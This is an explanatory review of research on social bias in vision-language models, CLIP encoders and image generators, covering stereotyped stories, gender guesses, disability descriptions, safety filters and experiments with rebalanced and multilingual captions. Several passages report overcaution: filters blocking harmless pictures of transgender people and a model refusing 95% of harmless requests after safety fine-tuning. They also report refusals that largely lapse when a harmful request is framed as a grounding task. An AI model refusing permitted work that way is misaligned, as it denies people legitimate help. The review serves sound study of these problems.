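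In their alternative, the prompt begins "I've attached my photo" and then asks for something unrelated to the person in it. In one task, the model writes a short story about an imaginary person and states the character's job, education, income and personality. In the others, it explains a term such as "entropy" or answers a multiple-choice exam question. The photographs came from FairFace, with 500 per group for the stories. They scored 20 models this way. They report refusal rates for five of them, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and none of the five refused any prompt in the sample tested.

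For gender, the bias score of a job in the stories is

$$100 \times |\,p_{\text{women}} - p_{\text{men}}\,|$$

where the two shares are the proportions of stories with that job that the model wrote for women's and for men's photographs. If 60 of 100 fictional nurses appear in stories for women, the score is 20. The researchers averaged such scores over jobs and other traits. For the explanations, a language model judged which of two versions was more technical.

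| Model | Stories, gender | Stories, race | Explanations, gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.3 | 19.5 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5 | 14.5 | 16.8 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 26.3 | 21.2 | 6.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.6 | 23.7 | 11.6 |
| InternVL3 14B | 37.6 | 24.5 | 14.4 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 48.0 | 26.5 | 2.9 |

Some of the differences are plainly stereotyped. GPT-4o put a mechanic in men's stories and a nurse in women's, and made a character middle-class for a White user and poor for a Black one. InternVL3.5 14B had the highest gender score for stories but one of the lowest for explanations, so a model that does well on one test may do badly on another. Asking a model not to judge people by their appearance hardly helped, lowering the story score of Qwen2.5-VL 7B, an open model from Alibaba, only from 27.3 to 25.2.

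Hirota and colleagues conclude that every model they tested is biased. This is less certain for the lowest scores, because even an unbiased model would score above zero. Twenty stories rarely split exactly ten to ten, so a job that appears in only 20 stories would score about 18 on average by chance alone. The published scores don't subtract this, so much of GPT-5's 14.5 could be noise. The explanations have far more comparisons per subject, so chance would give them a score of only about 2, which makes InternVL3 14B's 14.4 harder to attribute to chance.

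The story scores may also reflect stereotypes about fictional women, and not necessarily about the user. Hirota and colleagues allow a model to match the character's gender to the user's, and they leave that trait out of the score. But if a model writes about a woman for a female user and then gives the character a job typical of female characters, the score rises.

### When nobody can see the person's gender

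Even when a model answers, its polite wording can hide an association. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026), Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji generated 60 pictures of workers in each of 15 occupations, with faces and other signs of gender hidden. A person checked each picture and removed any that revealed the worker's gender.

Four open models then described what the worker was doing. Three almost always used neutral words such as "the person", but LLaVA-1.6 sometimes used gendered words, mostly male ones. The researchers next asked, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?"

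| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Guessed male, Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Scientist | 49% | 88% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Florist | 66% | 85% | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33% | 35% | 58% | 47% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88% | 88% | 97% | 92% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40% | 47% | 73% | 53% |
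| Makeup artist | 98% | 12% | 20% | 40% | 12% |

The models that gave neutral descriptions were therefore still strongly biased in their guesses. Occupational stereotypes alone can't explain this, because the models would then have guessed that hairdressers were female. The models seem to default to "male" for an unidentified person unless the occupation is very strongly associated with women. The question also names "male" first, and swapping the two words would show how much the order affects the guesses.

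Marin-Llobet and colleagues then examined the models' internal representations. A chat model divides a picture into patches and represents each as a vector, which changes from layer to layer. For each patch, the researchers found the 20 nearest vectors in a balanced list of male and female words and calculated

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{female words} - \text{male words}}{20}$$

They averaged this over the 5% of patches with the strongest scores. Pictures of firefighters leaned male in every layer. Pictures of florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers leaned female in the middle layers, but this lean faded or reversed before the last layer, and most of the guesses were male. A version of Qwen2-VL without instruction training showed a milder form of the same pattern, so the politeness training doesn't seem to have created it.

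A high female score for a picture of a florist might reflect the flowers in the shop more than any assumption about the florist. Changing a nurse's scrubs from blue to pink more than doubled the female score, which fits this explanation. But ten pictures without people scored close to zero, which suggests that scenery alone isn't enough to raise the score. The researchers also added a "female" direction to the vectors in the middle layers. This changed male guesses to female ones, while a random change of the same size did not. The internal association can therefore affect the answer, although it's less clear why it normally fades.

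Forcing a model to guess is an artificial test, and "person" is the right output when the model can't determine more. The hidden preference matters more when a developer reuses the model's internal vectors, for example to rank search results, because the association then affects the results directly, without a politely worded answer in between.

### Describing someone as disabled

In *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (Panda, Yadav and Malviya, 2026), 15 chat models described 200 synthetic photographs of people in ordinary situations. Each model first got a neutral request, then nine requests to describe the person "considering they may have" a disability of a given type. The photographs stayed the same and didn't show a disability. A language model compared each new description with the neutral one and checked it for unsupported inferences, stereotypes, pity and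 refusals.

| Model | Unsupported inference | Stereotype | Full or partial refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 0.0% | 41.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.9% | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 42.8% | 0.2% | 34.8% |
| Aya Vision (open version) | 75.3% | 10.3% | 12.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

In the paper's example, a neutral description mentions a calm, professional workspace. When the prompt mentions mental illness, the description of the same person changes to "withdrawn and tense", with lighting that suggests emotional strain. Openly stereotyped descriptions were rare, so a test that searched only for insults or clichés would have missed most of the change.

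Refusals make the raw rates misleading here as well. Mistral Small 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have similar raw speculation rates, but if Mistral's refusals contained no inferences, it speculated in about 66% of the descriptions it gave, compared with 42% for Gemini. GPT-4o's rate stays below 5% after the same correction, so refusals alone don't explain its low rate.

However, the prompt encourages models to speculate. A model told about a disability it can't see in the picture has to ignore the instruction or invent a connection. The high rates therefore show how readily models follow a misleading hint, more than how they would describe a photograph of someone using a wheelchair. Panda and colleagues propose studying visible signs of disability, such as assistive devices, as a next step.

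Unsupported inferences were fairly easy to reduce. A more careful prompt cut them from 39% to 4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 94% to 32% for Gemma 3 4B. Panda and colleagues also trained two small models to prefer the neutral descriptions, which worked even better.

### Deciding what is offensive or unsafe

Safety filters also apply a standard of what is appropriate. In Ungless and colleagues' tests, Stable Diffusion's safety checker replaced some images with black squares, most often for prompts with "transgender", including "Transgender man at a corporate event", but let through others that showed genitalia in detail. DALL·E 2 rejected some requests for a smiling trans person stroking a dog, perhaps because its filter reacted to "stroking" together with "trans". The filters thus blocked harmless pictures of a group whose images were already unusually sexual.

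Later systems have shown uneven standards too. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* cites earlier tests by the same author in which ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash moderated sexual content more strictly than violence, and content about women more strictly than content about men. Violent pictures of men were also easier to obtain than comparable pictures of women. One could defend this as protection for women, or criticise it for treating violence against men as more acceptable.

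Chat models' refusals also depend on which disability a prompt mentions. In Panda and colleagues' audit, refusals rose by about 19 percentage points when the prompt mentioned mental health and about 23 when it mentioned genetic or developmental conditions, but hardly at all when it mentioned vision or hearing disabilities.

None of these studies tested whether people in different cultures would make the same judgements. Ungless and colleagues' annotators all lived in Europe, and the moral ratings behind Q16 came only from the United States and Australia. To find out whose judgements a chat model reflects, researchers would have to show the same pictures to the model and to people in several countries, then compare the model's verdicts with each country's ratings separately. A model's verdicts could agree well with the combined average and still match one country's ratings whenever the countries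 disagree.

Ungless and colleagues surveyed some of the people most affected, non-cisgender people who were familiar with AI. Respondents widely rejected simple rules for limiting offensive content. They wanted developers to involve their communities, choose training data more carefully and let users customise the results.

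## Statistical links between captions and model behaviour

Counts of web captions and tests of trained models often show the same stereotypes. In LAION-400M, for example, captions of men contain crime words more often than captions of women, and CLIP-type models associate men with crime more strongly than women. A match on a single word could be a coincidence, so researchers have compared data and models across thousands of words, dozens of occupations or more than a hundred encoders to see how well a model's training data predicts its behaviour.

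### Predicting a model's lean from its captions

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* compares gender associations in data and models. Girrbach and colleagues took words for social categories, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", from a study of online image searches, and added the list that Hamidieh and colleagues had used to test CLIP. They kept only words that occur at least 100 times in LAION-400M, which left 2,261 from the image-search study and 356 from the CLIP list.

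For each word, they collected the images captioned with it, kept those that showed only women or only men, and calculated the percentage that showed women. If 800 of 1,000 such images captioned "nurse" showed women, the word's score would be 80%. They then measured how much more CLIP associated the same word with women than with men, using the same kind of standardised score as Hamidieh and colleagues. If "nurse" had an average similarity of 0.24 with pictures of women and 0.22 with pictures of men, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the score would be 1.

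When each word is plotted as a point, the two measures lie fairly close to a straight line. For the longer list, the correlation was between 0.75 and 0.84, depending on the set of pictures used, and R², a measure of how well the line fits, was between 0.57 and 0.71. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models. The fit was weaker for Hamidieh and colleagues' list, probably because it includes many adjectives that often describe things other than people.

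Girrbach and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion prompts such as "A picture of a sailor" and aimed for 100 images per word that showed exactly one person of clear gender. They used the share of women in these images to measure the model's gender lean for each word. R² was 0.64 for version 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4.

The best fit for CLIP, 0.71, came from pictures in LAION-400M. The CLIP models had trained on that dataset, so they had probably seen many of these pictures with their captions, which could make the fit better than it would be for new pictures. The fit was lower for the other two sets, Garcia and colleagues' labelled photographs and a collection of synthetic faces. These lower figures are probably a better guide to how the models treat unfamiliar images, although a face alone also gives a model less information than a whole person in a scene.

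### What "60 to 70%" means

The paper summarises these results by stating that a linear fit predicts 60 to 70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. The percentage is R², which compares the line's errors with the errors of a cruder guess:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_c (m_c - \hat{m}_c)^2}{\sum_c (m_c - \bar{m})^2}$$

Here m<sub>c</sub> is the model's lean for word c, m̂<sub>c</sub> is the lean that the line predicts from the captioned images, and m̄ is the average lean over all words. R² is 1 if the line predicts every word exactly, and 0 if it does no better than guessing the average. So "60 to 70% of gender bias" means 60 to 70% of the variation between words. Because the formula squares the errors, the percentage makes the predictions sound more accurate than they are. At an R² of 0.64, the typical error is still 60% as large as it would be from guessing the average for every word.

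R² isn't a share of the harm a model does, since it gives "client" and "criminal" equal weight. It also doesn't measure how skewed the model is. Suppose that women appear in 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the training images for four words, and in 5%, 20%, 35% and 50% of a generator's pictures for the same words. These points lie exactly on a line, so R² is 1, even though the generator shows women less often than the training images do for every word.

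Girrbach and colleagues attribute the remaining 30 to 40% to indirect or nonlinear effects of the data, or to models amplifying bias. Nonlinear effects seem small, because fitting a curve instead of a line raised R² by only one to three percentage points. Some of the remainder must be measurement error, so it can't all be attributed to the model. A word that appears in 100 captions might have only 30 images of people with a clear gender, and a share estimated from 30 images has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points.

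The results for race were inconclusive because too few images of non-White people had captions containing the relevant words. LAION-400M's captions contain crime words unusually often for people labelled Middle Eastern, and CLIP-type models associate Middle Eastern men with "terrorist". The captions plausibly caused this association, but this analysis doesn't confirm it.

### Why the fit doesn't prove a cause

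Pictures and text both reflect society, so a third factor could produce the correlation. For example, most nurses are women, which affects both how many photographs of female nurses are online and which pronouns, names and adjectives people write near the word "nurse".

Developers start training a CLIP model like OpenAI's from random weights, so society can influence its associations only through the training data and the developers' choices. The share of women in the pictures may directly affect these associations, or it may only correlate with other features of the data that do, such as the wording of the captions. If it only correlates, equalising the numbers of women and men captioned "nurse" would change the model less than the statistical link suggests.

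Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on parts of LAION-5B and used OpenAI's text encoder, but the shares of women came from LAION-400M. Those shares still predicted Stable Diffusion's gender skew about as well as they predicted CLIP's. Girrbach and colleagues expected the two LAION datasets to be similar, which is plausible, but if many web datasets share the same skews, a good fit can't show which dataset a model learned them from.

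One could check whether the captions in LAION-400M predict the behaviour of models trained on it better than the behaviour of models trained on other web data. Changing the data and retraining would be a stronger test, and some researchers have done this by rebalancing captions.

Counting the people pictured with a word also misses indirect, or second-order, links. Suppose few captions with the word "phlebotomist" come with a picture of a person, but many also contain "nurse", and most pictures captioned "nurse" show women. A model could then associate phlebotomists with women even if its few pictures of phlebotomists showed equal numbers of women and men. Girrbach and colleagues suggest modelling such links with label propagation, which spreads scores between linked items (here, words that appear together), but leave this to future work. If these links are strong, balancing the pictures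 for one word won't be enough to remove the association, because the model will still learn from the words around it.

### Do image generators exaggerate their training data?

An image generator might also make a skew in its data worse. Seshadri and colleagues tested this by comparing LAION's images for 62 occupations with images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They generated 500 images per occupation with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". If T is the percentage of women in the training images and G is the percentage in the generated ones, the amplification is

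$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images but 10% in the generated ones. These shares are 25 and 40 percentage points below an even split, so A, the increase in that distance, is 15 points. Averaged over all occupations and prompts, A was 12.57 points.

Most of this apparent amplification came from comparing training captions with test prompts that were worded differently. On average, 59.5% of the training captions for an occupation stated someone's gender, while the test prompts never did. Among engineers whose captions had no gender word, 10% were women, the same share as in the generated images. Likewise, in the earlier example of a hundred doctors, a generator that perfectly reproduced the gender split among those whose captions had no gender word would draw 79% men and seem to exaggerate the overall 70%.

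Captions and prompts also differed in meaning. Many captions with "president" were about heads of companies or organisations, but the generator's images showed heads of state. Seshadri and colleagues therefore used a language model to find the 500 captions closest to the prompt for each occupation. One such caption was "Portrait of President George H. W. Bush".

| Training captions used for comparison | Average amplification (points) | Range across the four prompts |
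|---|---|---|
| Random captions that name the occupation | 12.57 | 10.24–17.57 |
| Only those without gender words | 8.66 | 6.49–13.58 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 3.59–12.62 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 | 1.11–8.72 |

They also used the training captions as prompts. Amplification fell to 0.68 points, partly because many captions specify a gender and the generator produced the specified gender 98% of the time. For captions without a gender word, amplification was 2.05 points.

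The remaining gap of 4.35 points depends heavily on the prompt: it was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". For two of the four prompts, the researchers couldn't rule out a true average of zero. They also excluded occupations that leaned towards one gender in training and the other in generation, so the averages omit some of the cases in which the generator departed furthest from its data. They couldn't isolate the effect of the text encoder because OpenAI hasn't released the encoder's training data.

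These results are strong evidence that the training process itself adds little to the skew for most of these prompts. But users who ask for an engineer still get women only 10% of the time, although 25% of the engineers in the training images were women. Most of that difference arises because caption writers mention gender more often when a woman has a job they associate with men. A developer who counts only the people in the pictures will therefore underestimate how skewed the results of an ordinary prompt will be. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble the prompts people use.

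### Comparing 131 encoders

Another way to look for the influence of data is to compare models trained on different datasets. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* compares 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. The researchers ran 26 tests on each model, measuring which of two groups lay closer to pleasant words or images. They then used a regression to estimate how much the dataset mattered after controlling for architecture, model size and dataset size.

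Only the dataset had a statistically significant effect. The baseline for comparing dataset families was Conceptual 12M, a Google dataset whose builders had replaced people's names with a general "person" token. Models trained on LAION's data scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than this baseline, those trained on OpenAI's data 0.35 and those trained on WebLI 0.39. The highest coefficient, 0.61, was for DFN, a dataset whose builders used a neural network trained to select image-caption pairs.

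This fits with models picking up associations from their data, but comparing whole datasets does not isolate the effects of their pictures, captions, languages and filters. The researchers guess that removing names contributed to Conceptual 12M's low scores, but they did not test this. Conceptual 12M is also one of the smallest datasets in the comparison, with 12 million pairs, and a regression may not fully separate the effect of its size from that of its captions.

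"Bias" here also includes associations that have nothing to do with people. About a third of the tests compared flowers with insects, or musical instruments with weapons. Scores on those tests rose with a model's general accuracy, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.82, and the regression pools them with the tests about people. Part of DFN's high coefficient could therefore come from its models being better at associating flowers with pleasant things.

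In the gender tests, a positive score means that women are closer than men to pleasant words or images, so a higher score isn't necessarily worse for women. In two of the four versions of the gender test, more accurate models associated pleasantness more strongly with men. The study is useful evidence that the choice of data matters more than the choice of architecture, but its pooled coefficients don't reliably show which dataset is most biased against people.

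### Images and text inside a model

Stereotypes in chat models are harder to trace to captions, because they could come from the image encoder, the language model, or later instruction and safety tuning.

Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Images Speak Louder than Words*, separated the effects of images and text in GLIP. GLIP is an object detector, which takes a picture and a list of object names and marks where the objects are. The researchers measured how often it reported an object that wasn't there, such as a handbag, in pictures of men and in pictures of women. Their bias score is the gap between these two rates, added up over all objects.

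On 66 kinds of object in COCO, GLIP scored 1.434. Masking the people in the pictures lowered the score to 0.967, a drop of 32.6%. Replacing "man" and "woman" with "person" in the text lowered it to 1.212, a drop of 15.5%. On PASCAL-Sentence, another collection of captioned images, the same two changes lowered the score by 13.0% and 5.6%, respectively.

Causal mediation analysis then estimates which part of the network passes the effect on. The researchers kept the input picture unchanged but set the image encoder's attention heads (the components that combine information from different parts of a picture) to the state they would have had with the people masked. This achieved about 53% of the reduction from masking the people in the input. In a separate test, blurring the signs of gender in the image encoder's output reduced the bias score on COCO by 22% and hardly affected accuracy. A similar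 change to the text encoder reduced the score by 8%.

Weng and colleagues intervened in the model, which gives better evidence of cause than a correlation does. But the causes they found are parts of a trained model, and the experiment doesn't show which training captions or pictures gave those parts their associations. The comparison also favours images, because GLIP's text input was only a list of object names, as the researchers acknowledge, and because masking a person removes clothes and posture as well as gender.

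Some of the bias score is also noise. On COCO, two random halves of the pictures of men differed by 0.278, and those of women by 0.359. On PASCAL-Sentence, random splits gave almost half the full score of 0.763, so the small reductions there are especially uncertain.

### What the language model contributes

In a chat model, word patterns the language model has learned can override the picture. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave chat models a picture and a sentence with a missing word. In one example, women are playing soccer on a beach while men play volleyball, and the sentence begins "Some women are playing". A model may fill in "volleyball" because that word is more common than "soccer" in sentences about beaches.

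In all five models tested, the more strongly a model preferred the wrong word based on the text alone, the less likely it was to answer correctly. The models often still recognised what was in the picture. When Gemma 3 4B stuck to a wrong word suggested by the text, it correctly answered 93% of direct questions about the right word, such as whether anyone was playing soccer. But it rejected false statements, such as that the women were playing volleyball, only 16% of the time. This pattern could partly reflect a habit of saying yes, since "yes" was the right answer to the direct questions and "no" to the false statements.

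Fang and colleagues didn't test social stereotypes, but the same process could produce them. A chat model might call a female surgeon a nurse because of what its language model learned from text, even if its image encoder represented her accurately.

Hirota and colleagues compared the text-only model Qwen2.5-7B with its image-reading version, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They told the text-only model the user's gender in a sentence such as "Hi! I'm a woman", and gave the image-reading model a photograph of the user instead. On the story-writing task, the gender bias score was 21.43 for the text-only model and 27.32 for the image-reading model.

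The researchers offer two explanations. Photographs may trigger stereotypes more effectively because they reveal gender without stating it, or training on images and text may have strengthened the stereotypes. The comparison can't distinguish between these because it changed both the model and how the user's gender was conveyed. Giving both models the same sentence and no photograph would isolate the effect of the training. Still, the text-only model scored more than three quarters as high as the model trained on images and text. Chance inflates both scores, but a good part of the stereotyping in these stories probably doesn't depend on image captions.

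The two larger Gemma 3 models in the same study use the same image encoder with language models of different sizes. The 12-billion-parameter version had a gender score of 42.7 for stories, about twice the 27-billion-parameter version's 21.6. For explanations of technical terms, the smaller of the two scored lower, at 3.4 compared with 11.6. These differences also suggest that the encoder does not determine how strongly a chat model stereotypes its users.

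### Later tuning and refusals

Safety tuning doesn't fully account for the differences between chat models either. Gemma 3's developers report measures against harmful content, but the model often had higher bias scores than open models whose developers report none. The four commercial models had an average bias score of 19.0 for stories, compared with 29.3 for the open ones. Hirota and colleagues suggest that the commercial models score lower because companies monitor them and update them after release. This is plausible but untested, since the companies disclose too little about their data and tuning for researchers to rule out other causes.

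Tuning can also weaken the connection between a model's earlier associations and its later behaviour. Ghate and colleagues cite a study of language models in which reducing bias before fine-tuning did little to prevent discriminatory results afterwards. Ramos and colleagues tested ten image encoders and likewise found no significant link between bias before and after they connected the encoders to a language model.

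Training on images might also weaken the refusals a language model has already learned. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows that refusals can depend heavily on the form of the task. Before safety fine-tuning, the model refused 78.0% of harmful requests in one test set when it had to answer a question about a picture, but only 9.7% when it had to locate something in the picture. On a second test set, about social bias, the rates were 88.8% and 15.0%. Fine-tuning raised all four rates to between 92% and 97%.

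One explanation is that the model had learned to refuse in conversation but didn't extend this to a task that calls for coordinates. This would not mean that it had lost its existing refusals. Testing whether image-text training weakens those refusals would require giving the language model the same written requests before and after that training, a comparison the study doesn't include.

Fine-tuning a model to restore refusals can also make it refuse more harmless requests. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* cites results for another model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which refused 21% of the harmless requests in a test before safety fine-tuning and 95% after one version of it.

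## Training experiments with rebalanced, multilingual and rewritten captions

To find out how much captions affect a model, researchers can change the captions, train a new model and test it. Few do this, because training from scratch is expensive. An, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* that most methods for reducing social bias work on a finished model instead. Their method finds units in a trained encoder that respond to one group, such as women, and switches them off. In searches for 41 occupations with a CLIP model, this lowered a score for uneven gender results from 33.5 to between 16.2 and 21.5, depending on which encoder they changed. These results don't show how much the captions contributed to the bias.

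### Balancing men and women

In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 CLIP models, each on up to a billion image-caption pairs from Google's WebLI, to test whether balancing the data makes a model less biased. They measured two kinds of bias.

Representation bias concerns how often groups appear. Let s<sub>k</sub> be 1 if a pair shows group k and 0 otherwise, and let π<sub>k</sub> be the share that the dataset's builder is aiming for. Then

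$$\text{representation bias} = \max_k \left|\,\pi_k - \mathbb{E}[s_k]\,\right|$$

If the aim is an even split and 80% of the images show men, the bias is 0.3. A model's bias is calculated the same way, using the average probability it gives to each group instead of the group's share of the data.

Association bias concerns which words go with which group. If y<sub>r</sub> is 1 when a pair has label r, such as an occupation, then

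$$\text{association bias} = \max_{k,r} \left|\,\mathbb{E}[y_r \mid s_k = 1] - \mathbb{E}[y_r \mid s_k = 0]\,\right|$$

Suppose a dataset has 500 pictures of men, 60 of them pilots, and 500 pictures of women, 20 of them pilots. There is no representation bias, but the association bias for pilots is 12% minus 4%, or 8 percentage points. Dropping 40 of the male pilots leaves 20 pilots of each gender, but only 460 men. Dropping 40 women who aren't pilots then brings both biases to zero and leaves 92% of the original pictures.

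Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' algorithm does the same for many occupations at once. It calculates a probability of keeping each pair, and in their experiments it kept about 90% of the data. They inferred gender and occupation separately from the image and the text, and removed the correlation for every combination of the two. In principle, this also helps with the problem of the hundred doctors. If "female" and "male" are each no more common in captions with "doctor" than in other captions, the doctors without a gender word will have the same mix of men and women as other people without one.

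Balancing occupations may not be enough. A model might still associate pilots with men because cockpits look like machines and other captions connect machines with men. The researchers therefore made a second version of the data that also removed correlations between gender and "proxy" words generated by a language model, such as "computer" and "briefcase".

To test for representation bias, the researchers showed the models 8,000 pictures from ImageNet and compared the probabilities of "man" and "woman". Few ImageNet pictures show people, so a model should usually have no preference. Balancing reduced the difference between the two probabilities, and balancing the proxy words often reduced it further. This makes sense because a picture of a computer will be less similar to "man" if computers no longer appear mostly with men in the training data.

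For occupations, balancing reduced the bias in photographs of people, but adding the proxy words made the result worse, probably because the algorithm can't always satisfy every condition at once. Conditions for words like "briefcase" then compete with those for the occupations, and some of the correlation between gender and occupation stays in the data.

Some models trained on the original data for 90% of the time and on balanced data for the last 10%, which was enough to remove much of the representation bias. A model that had trained mostly on balanced data lost much of the benefit if the last 10% was unbalanced. Association bias changed more gradually and depended on how long the model had trained on balanced data, whether that came first or last.

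A plausible explanation is that the two tests depend on different amounts of learning. The ImageNet test compares only two labels, so a small shift in the vectors for "man" and "woman" can change the result for thousands of pictures. The association between gender and occupations is spread over many words and kinds of picture, and brief further training includes relatively few examples of each. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend balancing the data from the start.

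Balancing made the models more accurate at classification but less accurate at matching pictures with captions. The researchers traced both effects to the loss of pictures of people, which the algorithm dropped more often than others. ImageNet contains few people, but more than 40% of the pictures in COCO show them. The models could still tell men from women about as well as before, so the reduction in bias didn't come from losing that ability.

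The loss of accuracy disappeared when the researchers used SigLIP instead of CLIP and first removed pairs whose text matched the image poorly. They trained one version on the original data and one on balanced data, with 10 billion examples each. To measure association bias, they showed the model a man and a woman and had it choose which one had a given occupation. The first three rows give the largest difference for any occupation between how often it chose the man and how often it chose the woman.

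| | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Gender gap, FairFace | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
| Gender gap, UTKFace | 38.2 points | 33.7 points |
| Gender gap, MIAP | 28.4 points | 20.5 points |
| ImageNet accuracy | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| COCO, right caption in the top five | 86.0% | 87.1% |

The first gap means the model chose one gender about 69% of the time for its most biased occupation. After balancing, this fell to 65%. The small gains in accuracy could be chance, but there is no sign that balancing reduced accuracy.

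These results are direct evidence that the data causes part of the bias. However, balancing the data shrank the gaps by only 12% to 28%, so much of the bias can remain. Some of what remains may come from errors in the gender and occupation labels, or from indirect links through words that weren't balanced. The SigLIP experiment also included the proxy words, which had made association bias worse in the earlier runs, so balancing occupations alone might have worked better. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing helps but is "insufficient" without other methods.

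### English-only and global captions

Many developers have trained CLIP-type models on English captions alone, either by choice or because their filter favoured English. Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, tested what models lose as a result. They trained SigLIP models on three versions of WebLI: only the pairs with English captions, the pairs in all languages, and those same multilingual pairs with every caption translated into English. Each training run processed 10 billion pairs, and they trained three models per version to check for chance differences.

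| Accuracy | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks around the world | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Household objects (Dollar Street) | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| COCO, right caption ranked first | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% |

The English-only models mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for Toronto's CN Tower, and São Paulo's cathedral for a basilica in Montreal. The test uses English names for the landmarks, which may partly explain why translating the captions helped so much. But translation can't explain the 2.4-point gain from the untranslated global captions.

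Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of everyday objects in homes in 63 countries, each labelled with the household's monthly income. The English-only model recognised 29.9% of the objects in the poorest homes and 62.4% in the richest, a gap of 32.5 points. With translated global captions, the gap was 27.4 points. Accuracy changed most for poorer households, but it fell for pictures from North America and Europe, so the gap may have narrowed partly because results worsened for richer households.

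Pouget and colleagues avoided most of the trade-off by training a model on global data first and then briefly on English data. It matched or beat the English-only models on ImageNet and COCO, and still did better on the cultural tests. Models that started with English data remained behind on the cultural tests even after brief further training on global data. Association bias likewise persisted after a short correction at the end of training.

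Nguyen and colleagues found that translation helped even on ImageNet. They scored how well the text fitted the image in each of the 128 million DataComp pairs they had translated into English, then trained CLIP models on the best-scoring pairs. The last column shows each model's accuracy in its worst region on GeoDE, a dataset of photographs of common objects from six world regions.

| Training data | Pairs | ImageNet | GeoDE, worst region |
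|---|---|---|---|
| Best pairs with original captions | 25.6 million | 31.6% | 68.8% |
| The same images with translated captions | 25.6 million | 30.4% | 66.8% |
| Best pairs, chosen after translation | 25.6 million | 32.9% | 70.9% |
| Best pairs with English originals only | 16.0 million | 28.3% | 66.6% |
| First and third sets together | 51.2 million | 33.6% | 72.5% |

The second row shows that translating the captions without changing the images made the model slightly worse, so the benefit came from choosing different images. Before translation, the scoring model gave English captions higher scores, as CLIP did in Hong and colleagues' audit, and rejected useful pictures because their captions were in other languages. Once all the captions were in English, most of the best-scoring ones were translations. Using both kinds of caption raised accuracy by 4.2 points across GeoDE and by 5.5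 points for Africa.

Global data raised ImageNet accuracy in the study by Nguyen and colleagues but lowered it in the one by Pouget and colleagues. The amount of English data probably explains much of the difference. Nguyen and colleagues started with a small pool in which only 16 million English pairs were good enough to use, so foreign captions made up for a shortage. Pouget and colleagues trained on billions of pairs, and each foreign pair replaced an English one that would have helped more on an American test. Nguyen and colleagues also kept only pairs whose image and caption matched well, while Pouget and colleagues filtered their global data very lightly.

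Neither study shows that training on captions in more languages makes a model less prejudiced. Pouget and colleagues say explicitly that they studied whether models recognise things from different places, which is a separate matter from stereotypes. A model trained on Brazilian captions could learn the names of more cathedrals and also Brazilian stereotypes about who works as a maid.

### A hundred times more data

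A large enough dataset contains many examples of even rare subjects. Wang and colleagues tested how much this helps by training SigLIP models on 1, 10 and 100 billion pairs. They sampled the smaller sets at random from the largest and trained every model for the same number of steps, which meant repeating the smallest set 100 times. The random sampling avoids a weakness of the comparisons between LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en, which LAION had filtered differently.

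Going from 10 to 100 billion image-text pairs made no significant difference on ImageNet, COCO and similar tests. It helped much more with pictures from less common places. A mid-sized model's accuracy at identifying the country in which a Dollar Street photograph was taken rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. Retrieval also improved more in languages that are rare on the web than in common ones.

Gender bias didn't improve. The researchers had the models choose between "Male" and "Female" for random ImageNet pictures:

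| Share labelled "Male" | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 83.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| Medium model | 88.2% | 86.4% | 85.5% |
| Large model | 86.8% | 85.0% | 86.6% |

These figures show a strong default when the models have to choose one of the two words, but they don't mean that the models would mention men when describing a teapot. A hundredfold increase in data did not change this default. Association bias also stayed about the same, with the models still matching men and women differently to pairs of occupations such as "nurse" and "doctor" or "secretary" and "manager". One would expect this if the extra captions came from the same web and reflected the same habits.

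Wang and colleagues report that more data reduced differences in accuracy between groups. Their results support this for world regions but barely for income. The accuracy gap between income groups on Dollar Street fell from 32.5 to 29.0 points for the small model, rose slightly for the medium one and stayed the same for the large one.

To test the effect of filtering, the researchers also compared models trained on 5 billion English pairs selected by OpenAI's CLIP with models trained on a random English sample of the same size. Filtering improved results on ImageNet and similar tests but worsened them on cultural diversity. Both sets were in English, so the filter's preference for English can't be the only cause of the loss. A filter trained on the researchers' own multilingual data had the same drawback, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to OpenAI's model.

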